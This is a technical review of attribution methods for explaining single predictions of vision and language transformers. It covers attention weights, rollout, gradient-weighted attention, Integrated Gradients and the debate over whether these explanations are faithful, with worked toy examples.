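# Explaining single predictions of vision and language transformers: attribution methods, their faithfulness and how they are tested

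## What does explaining one prediction mean?

Attribution methods are procedures for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. They divide the input into parts, such as the words of a sentence or small squares of an image, and give each part a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. The list of numbers is called an attribution. Showing the numbers as colours over the text or image produces a heatmap, which many papers call a saliency map.

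People who have to act on predictions need them explained. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a clinician who needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer looking for the irrelevant feature that caused a model's mistake. They also discuss US credit law, which requires a lender who refuses a loan to tell the applicant the principal reasons, even if the refusal came from a model whose workings nobody can read directly.

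Most current language models and many image classifiers are transformers, a type of neural network that can mix information from every part of the input. We need to follow an input through that mixing to see what an attribution has to account for.

### From tokens to a logit

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which was designed for machine translation. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that nearly the same architecture works on images. Its Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get an embedding. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut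 into patches of 16 by 16, becomes a sequence of 196 tokens. Both kinds of model also add information about each token's position in the sequence.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve of them in the smallest ViT. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. In the attention block, three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the model takes the dot product of that position's query *q* with the key *k* of every position it may draw on, and divides by √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in a key. That gives a score *s* for each position. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total:

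*aⱼ* = exp(*sⱼ*) / Σ exp(*sₘ*), with *sⱼ* = *q*·*kⱼ* / √*d*

The results are the attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values, *o* = Σ *aⱼvⱼ*. This computation is called an attention head, and a block runs several in parallel, each with its own matrices. In ViT and in BERT, a widely used text classifier, every position draws on every other. In models that generate text, a position may draw only on itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero.

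The feed-forward block processes each position separately, using two learned linear maps with a non-linear function between them. The model adds each block's output to its input, an arrangement called a residual connection. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that modern models normalise the vector before each block. Normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Some language models, such as Llama 2, leave out the subtraction. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, the effect of any one contribution to the vector depends on the others.

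A classifier such as BERT or ViT adds a class token to the input that doesn't represent any word or patch. The token's vector collects information through attention, and a final learned layer uses the resulting vector to compute one logit, or raw score, per class. A generative language model instead uses the final vector at the last position to compute a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

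Because the blocks only add to the running vector, Ferrando and colleagues can hold the last normalisation fixed and write the logits as a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original embedding. So it makes sense to ask what one head adds to one logit. It is harder to say what one word adds, since by the later layers the vector at any position holds information from many words. Newer designs complicate this further. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in hybrid-attention models such as Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, only a minority of layers keep a store of keys and values that grows with the text.

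### Which prediction, for which class, compared with what

Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, sort explanation methods by several properties, two of which define the scope here. The first is whether an explanation is local, covering a single input, or global, covering the model's behaviour over the whole range of data. The second is whether the explanation is post-hoc, produced by a method applied to a trained model without changing it, or comes from a self-explanatory model, which produces it together with the prediction.

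A method is task-agnostic when the same procedure applies to any image or text task, without task-specific components. This is possible because transformers turn both image patches and word pieces into vectors. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), for instance, applied one attribution method to both BERT and ViT in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*. Such methods can also explain generated text if each token in the vocabulary is treated as a class. The method in *AtMan* (2023) explains individual tokens that a model generates in response to a picture and a prompt, and it can score either input. However, a general method may not work equally well everywhere. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Transparent AI* that techniques from older, simpler models often transfer badly to language models because they fail to capture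 how attention moves information.

An explanation also needs a target, usually the logit of one class, which need not be the class the model picked. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one can ask what counted towards "cat" and, separately, what counted towards "dog". An attribution that changes with the class is called class-specific. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) observed that many computer-vision methods returned much the same heatmap for both classes. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights together across layers, always returns the same heatmap for both because its formula doesn't include the class.

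A feature's contribution is always measured against a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual choices as a vector of zeros, the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. Their survey concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions of this kind. They also warn against reading attributions as causal effects, because most attributions are causal only under further assumptions about how the data arose.

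### Three words and one head

A toy model is enough to show how much hangs on the baseline. A film-review classifier with a single attention head receives the words "superb", "acting" and "overall". The class token's query gives them scores of 0, 0.69 and 0. Exponentiated, these are 1, 2 and 1, which sum to 4, so the attention weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Suppose the values, measured by what each would add to the "positive" logit at full weight, are 4, 1 and 0. The head then outputs

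1/4 × 4 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 1.5

and, since nothing else in the toy model touches the logit, 1.5 is the number to explain.

The most direct approach is to remove a token and measure how much the output falls. This fall is the token's leave-one-out score. Removing "superb" takes its key and value out of the head. The query and the other keys stay the same, so the exponentials for "acting" and "overall" are still 2 and 1, but the sum of all the exponentials falls to 3. Their weights rise to 2/3 and 1/3, and the output drops from 1.5 to 0.67, so the score of "superb" is 0.83. The same steps give the scores of the other two tokens.

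| Word | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Output without the word | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| acting | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| overall | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |

In the last row, removing "overall" raises the output by half a point, even though the word has a value of 0 and contributes nothing to the sum. This happens because the head computes an average. "Overall" takes a quarter of the weight, which passes to the other two words when it is removed. Removing "acting" also raises the output. It adds 0.5 to the sum, but it takes up half the weight, some of which would otherwise go to "superb".

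Engineers have worked out the general rule for a practical purpose, namely deciding which tokens a language model can drop from memory while it writes. *PeekKV* (2026) contains a proof that when a token with weight *a* goes, every remaining weight grows by the factor 1/(1 − *a*). The output without the token is therefore (*o* − *av*)/(1 − *a*), and subtracting this from *o* leaves

leave-one-out score = *a*/(1 − *a*) × (*v* − *o*)

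For "overall" that is 1/3 × (0 − 1.5) = −0.5. Bilal and colleagues, who use the same formula, conclude that attention alone does not determine a token's importance, because the token's value must also differ from the head's current output. Removing a token whose value equals that output has no effect on the head, whatever the token's attention weight.

We could instead define a missing word as one that keeps its attention weight but has its value set to 0. The scores are then 1, 0.5 and 0 (the fourth column of the table), which add up to 1.5, whereas the leave-one-out scores add up to −0.17. Both sets of scores are arithmetically correct, but they are based on different definitions of a missing word, and the sign of the score for "acting" differs between them.

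The formula is not enough for a full transformer, because deleting a word from the input also changes the keys and values that later layers compute for the remaining words. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) includes a similar analysis of deletion, with the caveat that it covers one head and leaves out the full downstream effect. True leave-one-out scores require running the whole model again for each token, which means 197 runs for the 196-patch image.

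Negative scores also occur in real models. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, an early paper on this approach, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from film reviews and measured the change in the probability that a model gave to the correct label. Their models were recurrent networks, which preceded transformers in language processing. In the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", the word "revelatory" scored −0.90 because the model gave the correct label a higher probability without it. Li and colleagues recommended using such scores to find words that cause a model's errors.

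### Four families of methods

Removal methods generalise the leave-one-out score. They blank out one or more tokens, run the model again and compute scores from the change in the output. Attention methods use the attention weights as scores, either from one layer or combined over several. Gradient methods compute how steeply the logit rises or falls as each token's embedding changes slightly. Relevance propagation passes the output back through the model layer by layer. It divides each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so that the total stays roughly constant.

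*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) groups gradients with relevance propagation because both run backward through the network's internals. It distinguishes them from Shapley-value methods, which need only the model's inputs and outputs. Shapley values come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff.

### Faithful, or only convincing

When there are several lists of scores for one prediction, we need a way to decide which to believe. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They argue that asking whether a heatmap makes sense tests its plausibility, when we should test its faithfulness.

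The two can differ even in the toy model. A heatmap that colours "superb" and "acting" and leaves "overall" blank looks right to anyone who reads film reviews. But a reader might take the colour on "acting" to mean that removing the word would lower the review's score, when it would raise it from 1.5 to 2. The score of −0.5 for "overall" looks like a bug, but it correctly reflects the effect of removing that word.

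Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which such explanations hid a model's reliance on race or gender.

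Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. Comparing a heatmap with the words that annotators marked as important also fails, because annotators mark what a model *ought* to use, and a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may well look wrong. Checking whether explanations help users make better decisions does not work either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though every heatmap was false by design.

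They were also sceptical of a yes-or-no standard for faithfulness. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and anyone who searches hard enough will always find an input on which the two differ. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

"Reasoning process" is still hard to define for a stack of matrix multiplications. Shanklin and colleagues refer to the model's behaviour on a particular input, which one can at least test by changing the input and running the model again. Even so, they show that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, because the measures interpret the explanations differently. The toy example supports this, since 1, 0.5 and 0 correctly describe how the head's sum came about, and 0.83, −0.5 and −0.5 correctly describe what deletion would do. Researchers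 have not settled on a single test since. A thesis from the same year, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes faithfulness as an "open validation problem".

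## Can attention weights serve as the explanation?

Attention weights are the easiest scores to obtain because the model already computes them. They look like shares of the credit, but they leave out the values they multiply. In the three-word review, "acting" has the largest weight, and "overall" has the same weight as "superb". Multiplying each weight by its value instead gives 1 for "superb", 0.5 for "acting" and 0 for "overall".

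By 2019, many papers had presented attention heatmaps as insight into a model's decisions. That year, two studies tested the practice, and a third disputed the conclusions of one of them.

### The dispute over recurrent models

None of the three studies tested a transformer. In most of their models, an encoder produced a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer then averaged the hidden states into one vector, from which a final layer predicted the class. The encoder was usually a recurrent network such as an LSTM, which passes information from word to word.

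Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test the agreement, they compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by leave-one-out score, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. On posts about hockey and baseball, the average τ with gradients was around 0.1. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the τ with gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the encoder causes the disagreement, because an LSTM's hidden state for one word also holds information from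 other words, so a weight on the hidden state is not a weight on the word.

In the other test, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random, and they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. Both changes often left the output almost the same. In one negative review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. Detecting diabetes in hospital discharge notes was an exception. A few words in those notes reveal the diagnosis, and shuffling the weights on notes of diabetic patients changed the output considerably.

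In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker requirement, that the weights correctly rank the hidden states rather than the original words. They set weights to zero from the highest down and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, which is the same operation as deleting a word from the toy head. They then counted how many weights they had to remove before the predicted class changed.

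In their hierarchical models, which attend over a document's sentences, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight left the decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases. They also ranked items by gradient. In every model with an encoder, cases where removing items by gradient changed the decision sooner were at least 1.6 times as common as cases where removing them by attention did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that the problem is the mixing of information between words.

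In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace found but objected to the altered weights. They argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. They also pointed out that a trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned along with the rest of the model, and nobody had shown that any model would produce the alternative weights. Searching for those weights separately for each text also makes the task too easy, since an average IMDb review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to match.

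They proposed four tests of their own. In one, they forced all the attention weights to be equal. On a news-topic task, this barely lowered the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms (0.964 to 0.960), so they dropped that task, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On a diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies from this randomness alone. It varied widely for notes without a diabetes diagnosis, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

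Next they trained a complete adversary, a second model whose loss rewards matching the first model's predictions while moving its attention away, over all texts at once. It succeeded to a degree. On IMDb its predictions differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, while its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at 0.69. Finally, they supplied fixed attention weights from various sources to a simple network that sees each word in isolation, and trained it to classify. Its F1 scores were:

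| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself, and on film reviews the adversary's weights were worse than equal weights. So ordinary attention carries information about which words matter for the task. However, a faithful explanation must describe what the first model's prediction depended on, and weights can be useful to a second model without doing that. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves concluded that the existence of adversaries should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation, though it may still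 provide a plausible one.

Later work found that whether attention weights can serve as the explanation depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the trained-adversary method failed to produce different attention on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), adversarial weights made imitations of a model lose more accuracy when that model had also learned to fill in masked words. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), shuffling the weights changed the outputs significantly once the LSTM was modified to keep its hidden states more distinct from each other.

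These results only partly apply to transformers. The mixing problem should be worse, because every layer after the first attends to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. BERT-base also has 144 sets of weights to choose from, one for each of the twelve heads in its twelve layers. But attention is the only way for information to move between positions in a transformer, whereas an LSTM moves it before attention begins. The full set of weights therefore limits which words can influence the class token. Methods designed for transformers try to use this, either by including the value vectors, which the weights leave out, or by following the weights through the layers.

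### Adding the values back

An attention head outputs a sum of weighted vectors, one per token. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) therefore score each token by the length, or norm, of its vector in that sum, ‖*αf*(*x*)‖. Here *α* is the attention weight and *f*(*x*) is the value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. In the toy head, where values are single numbers, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.

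On 992 passages from Wikipedia, BERT's heads put large weights on punctuation and on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, but these tokens contributed little when measured by norm. For the separator, weight and value length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. Value lengths were also smaller for frequent words, but weights were not. Kobayashi and colleagues then used weights and norms separately to match each English word with its German source in a German-to-English translation model. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms.

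However, a norm has no sign. If "superb" had a value of −4, it would still score 1, even though it would count against "positive". A norm also isn't specific to any class. It measures how much a token adds to a vector, not how that addition changes a logit.

### Attention sinks and registers

The separator token is an example of an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. In generative models the sink is usually at the start of the text. The softmax forces each head's weights to sum to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. A token with a small value vector can receive this weight while adding almost nothing to the output. Kobayashi and colleagues' result supports this explanation for BERT.

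"Overall" would become a sink in the toy head if the exponential of its score rose from 1 to 12. The weights would then be 1/15, 2/15 and 12/15, and a heatmap would show "overall" with 80% of the attention, although it would still add nothing to the sum. The sink would nevertheless lower the output from 1.5 to 0.4, and removing it would raise the output to 2.

Sinks can also distort statistics about attention. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention declines with distance in generative models. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, measured attention to the token 100 places back was 3.7 times that to the token five places back. They discarded the 100-token measurement because their sample at that distance included the sink at the beginning of the text.

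A related problem in vision transformers is that attention maps can show bright spots on empty background, which are easy to misread as evidence that the model relies on the background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traces these spots to unusually long vectors that several large models produce for a small fraction of patches, mostly in uniform background areas. These vectors hold less information than others about the patch's own pixels and position, and more about the image as a whole, so the models appear to reuse uninformative patches as storage. Taking the value vectors into account need not remove the spots, because the class token does read useful information there, even though the location is misleading. The remedy is to train the model with a few extra learned tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. The model then uses the registers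 for storage, and the attention maps become much cleaner.

### Following attention through the layers

A heatmap of the last layer shows which final vectors the class token draws on, but each of those vectors is already a mixture. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the mixture back to the input. Both start from the residual connection. If *V* holds the vectors entering a layer and *A* its attention weights averaged over heads, they approximate the layer's output as

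*V* + *AV* = (*A* + *I*)*V*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which has each position drawing entirely on itself. Each row of *A* + *I* sums to 2, so they divide by 2 to get shares again. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices together across the *L* layers:

rollout = ½(*A*_L + *I*) × … × ½(*A*₂ + *I*) × ½(*A*₁ + *I*)

The row for the class token gives the scores. Each entry is the sum of the weights of all paths from the class token down to one input token, where the weight of a path is the product of the shares along it.

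To see this in numbers, put a second layer underneath the toy head. In this lower layer, "acting" gives 0.8 of its attention to "superb" and 0.2 to itself, while every other token attends only to itself. After averaging with the identity, "acting" draws 0.4 on "superb" and 0.6 on itself. In the upper layer the class token's weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 become 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125, with 0.5 left for the class token itself. The scores are then:

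- **superb:** 0.125 × 1 directly, plus 0.25 × 0.4 through "acting", which makes 0.225
- **acting:** 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15
- **overall:** 0.125 × 1 = 0.125

"Superb" now comes first, because much of what the class token reads at "acting" came from "superb".

Attention flow uses the same network but treats the shares as pipe capacities. It finds the largest amount that could flow from the class token to each input token, with each path limited by its narrowest pipe. "Superb" can receive 0.125 directly and 0.25 through "acting", a total of 0.375. "Acting" gets 0.25 and "overall" 0.125. The method calculates each maximum separately, so the pipe from the class token to "acting" counts in full for both "acting" and "superb". As a result, flow tends to spread credit over a group of tokens. It is also slow, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

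Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the effect on the prediction with the word's scores. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, rollout 0.71 and flow 0.70. On DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, classifying film reviews, all three correlated poorly with gradients (0.09, 0.13 and 0.14), so the success on verbs doesn't generalise well. Abnar and Zuidema also warned against applying either method unchanged to generative models, whose one-way attention biases the scores towards the beginning of the text.

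Eggen and colleagues cite a proof that attention flow scores are Shapley values and that raw attention weights can't be. These Shapley values fairly divide the flow through the attention network, but not necessarily the logit.

Rollout makes several approximations. It gives the residual connection and the attention block equal shares, regardless of the lengths of the vectors they contribute. It leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) also criticises it for assuming that information flows linearly. Rollout's heatmap is the same for every class because the model computes all the attention matrices before the final layer turns the class token's vector into logits. Since attention weights are never negative, rollout adds up evidence for and against a class instead of letting the two cancel.

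### Weighting attention by its gradient

The gradient of a class's logit with respect to an attention weight is specific to that class and has a sign. It measures how fast the logit would rise if that weight alone increased. In the toy head, the gradient is the word's value, since the output is the sum of weights times values. Multiplying weight by gradient therefore gives 1, 0.5 and 0 again. Eggen and colleagues describe the product as a first-order estimate of what attention contributes to the logit. The estimate is exact for one head, but in a deep network it assumes that the rest of the model behaves approximately linearly. These scores differ from the leave-one-out scores because the gradient treats each weight as free to change by itself, although the softmax makes the weights sum to 1.

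Chefer and colleagues built this idea into rollout in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. For each attention matrix, they compute the gradient of the chosen class's output and a matrix of relevance scores, which divide that output among the attention weights using relevance propagation rules. They multiply the two matrices entry by entry, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix. As in rollout, they multiply the results across layers and read off the class token's row. For an image, they arrange the patch scores in a grid and enlarge it to the original size.

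Most of the benefit seems to come from the weighting rather than from multiplying across layers. In a test that used the scores to mark out objects in images, the full method classified 79.7% of pixels correctly. A version that used only the last layer reached 78.3%, and one that used only a layer near the input reached 60.3%.

In a follow-up, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance scores with the attention weights themselves:

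*Ā* = average over heads of (gradient × *A*)⁺

The ⁺ sets negative entries to zero. A running matrix *R* starts as the identity, and each layer updates it to *R* + *ĀR*. This is simpler to implement than relevance propagation, which needs special code for every type of layer. On ViT, it performed almost as well as the earlier method. In a test that masked the most relevant pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve was 17.3%, against 17.0% for the earlier method, where lower is better.

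Setting negative entries to zero hides evidence against a class. Suppose the model in the toy example also has a "negative" logit, to which the three words would add −2, 1 and 0 at full weight. The products are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the logit is 0. After clipping, only "acting" keeps a score. The heatmap is class-specific, as intended, but it doesn't show that "superb" cancelled the evidence from "acting".

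### Models with two inputs

The follow-up was mainly meant to cover models that take both text and images. Some of these join the words and image regions into one sequence, and the update above works unchanged. Others keep two sequences and link them by co-attention, in which queries from one sequence attend to keys and values from the other. For these models, Chefer and colleagues keep four running matrices: text to text, image to image, text to image and image to text. The first two start as identity matrices, and the other two start at zero because no information has yet passed between the text and the image.

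When text tokens attend to each other, they also pass on whatever they have already absorbed from the image. So the method updates two matrices, *R*(text, text) and *R*(text, image), by adding *Ā* times the old matrix. When text attends to the image, the relevance has to cross over:

*R*(text, image) ← *R*(text, image) + *R̄*(text, text)ᵀ × *Ā* × *R̄*(image, image)

The outer factors account for the mixing that has already taken place within each sequence. The bar on *R* means that it has been rescaled. Multiplying by gradients makes the accumulated entries small compared with the identity, so the method removes the identity, scales each remaining row to sum to 1, and adds the identity back. To account for text information that had gone into the image and now returns, the method also adds *Ā* times *R*(image, text) to *R*(text, text). At the end, the class token's row in *R*(text, text) contains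 the scores for the words, and its row in *R*(text, image) contains the scores for the image regions.

They tested the rules on LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its accuracy held up well even after they removed more than 80% of the image tokens, starting with those scored least relevant. For DETR, an object detector in which each detected object has its own query, they turned the scores into object outlines on 5,000 images. With the matching threshold relaxed for all methods, average precision was 13.1, compared with 7.2 for their earlier method. However, matching outlines tests plausibility more than faithfulness, since a detector might recognise a bus by the road beneath it.

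### Later variants

Researchers have since changed almost every part of this method. LeGrad, which Bousselham and colleagues introduced in 2024 for vision transformers, drops the attention weight and combines only the clipped gradients over several layers. In the toy head, this would give scores of 4, 1 and 0. These scores reflect how much the output would increase if a word received more attention, so a word can score high even if it receives hardly any attention.

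*FocusViT* (2026) keeps the product of attention and gradient but weights each head separately and skips layers that do not help. It chooses the layers by measuring faithfulness on validation data, and its abstract reports better faithfulness and sparsity than existing methods. Some of that advantage may come from selecting layers for faithfulness, which the evaluation also measures.

Eggen and colleagues average the clipped products over all layers and heads instead of multiplying them, and then compute Shapley values from the result. In one version, the payoff of a group of tokens is the sum of the class token's entries for them. Each token's Shapley value is then its own entry, so computing Shapley values adds nothing to the gradient-weighted attention. Another version uses the interactions between pairs of words, where the way credit is divided does affect the result.

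Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network. Its input for each token is 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, which are the weights from the class token to that token and back in each of the twelve heads. Mihaila trained the network to predict which words people mark as reasons for a label. On hate-speech detection, a type of task absent from its training, it reached an F1 score of 0.473 against human markings, compared with 0.396 for the best of thirteen other methods. Mihaila defends using human markings as the standard by arguing that deletion tests produce unnatural inputs. But by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, a network that learns to imitate human reasons will be convincing whether or not BERT used those reasons. Mihaila also trained the network only on examples that BERT had classified correctly.

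### Changing attention in generative models

The 2019 dispute concerned classifiers. Dangal and Shakya extended it to models that generate text: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two versions of LLaMA-3.2. They focused on function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation), which might help a model carry context across a clause. They added a constant of up to 2 to the score of every function token before the softmax, in all layers and heads. The largest constant raised attention to these tokens by 16 to 24%.

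The intervention had little benefit. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short range but got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer range, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, though this result comes from only two runs. By contrast, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of what the model computes at their positions, and that average attention mostly describes processing without controlling it.

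The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A small increase in a token's score changes a head's output in proportion to *a*(*v* − *o*), the weight times the gap between the token's value and the current output. Adding 2 to the score of "acting" in the toy head would raise its weight from 0.50 to 0.88 but lower the output from 1.5 to 1.12. If function tokens have values close to what the heads already output, more attention to them will barely change the output, even in a model that depends heavily on attention. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 or more.

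They also tested whether the decline of attention with distance predicts how well a model retrieves a fact. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the correct name above three distractors in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention declines faster in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so its lower score is what one would expect if attention mattered, although Dangal and Shakya read the result as the opposite. The stronger evidence for their view is that both models retrieved better at 80 tokens than at 10, where they scored about 36%, even though attention had fallen steeply. This evidence is also uncertain, because moving the fact further away changed its distance from the distractors too.

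## How do gradients become scores for words and image patches?

The gradient-weighted methods in the previous section differentiate the logit with respect to the attention weights. Differentiating the logit with respect to the input instead gives scores for words and pixels directly. This works for any differentiable network, with or without attention, and in its simplest form requires one backward pass.

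### From a slope to a score

Saliency, the simplest method, scores an input number *xᵢ* by the gradient of the logit *y*, often as an absolute value:

saliency = ∂*y*/∂*xᵢ*

This measures how fast the logit would change if *xᵢ* changed slightly. In a linear model, the gradient is the coefficient of *xᵢ*, and the contribution of *xᵢ* is the coefficient times its value. Input × gradient applies the same product to a network:

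input × gradient = *xᵢ* × ∂*y*/∂*xᵢ*

In an image, *xᵢ* is one colour channel of one pixel. In text, each word is an embedding of several hundred numbers (768 in BERT-base) that mean nothing to a reader individually, so a word's score is usually the sum of the products over its embedding. This sum is the rate at which the logit changes as the whole embedding is scaled up. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, justify adding the products, rather than, say, taking the largest, by noting that a sum preserves the total. A patch's score is likewise the sum over its pixels and channels. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, average the colour channels instead, which doesn't change the ranking of the pixels but divides the total by three.

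Suppose that in the toy head, a word's attention score and value both scale in proportion to its embedding, while the query stays fixed. "Superb" has an attention score of 0, so scaling its embedding affects only its value, and input × gradient gives 1/4 × 4 = 1. "Overall" gets 0. "Acting" adds 0.5 through its value, but a larger embedding also raises its attention score. This shifts attention toward a word whose value (1) is below the head's output (1.5), which subtracts 0.5 × 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.17 and leaves "acting" with 0.33. The three attributions add up to 1.33, although the output is 1.5.

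### Where the slope is flat

A gradient only describes the function very close to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function of one variable:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

The function rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so saliency and input × gradient are both 0, even though *x* is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

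Their solution, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1.

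A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral's true value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They also used the scores to find faults in models. One model, which predicted what type of answer a question called for, treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry model, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led the researchers to an error in the network's design.

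### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

SmoothGrad addresses a different problem, namely that gradients can change erratically between almost identical inputs. It adds random noise *ε* to the input many times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad = average of ∂*f*(*x* + *ε*)/∂*xᵢ*

For text, SmoothGrad adds the noise to the embeddings. Sarpong and Commey show that averaging signed gradients, rather than their absolute values, gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. But averaging doesn't solve the saturation problem. In the example above, noise of about 0.1 around *x* = 2 stays in the flat region, so SmoothGrad also gives 0.

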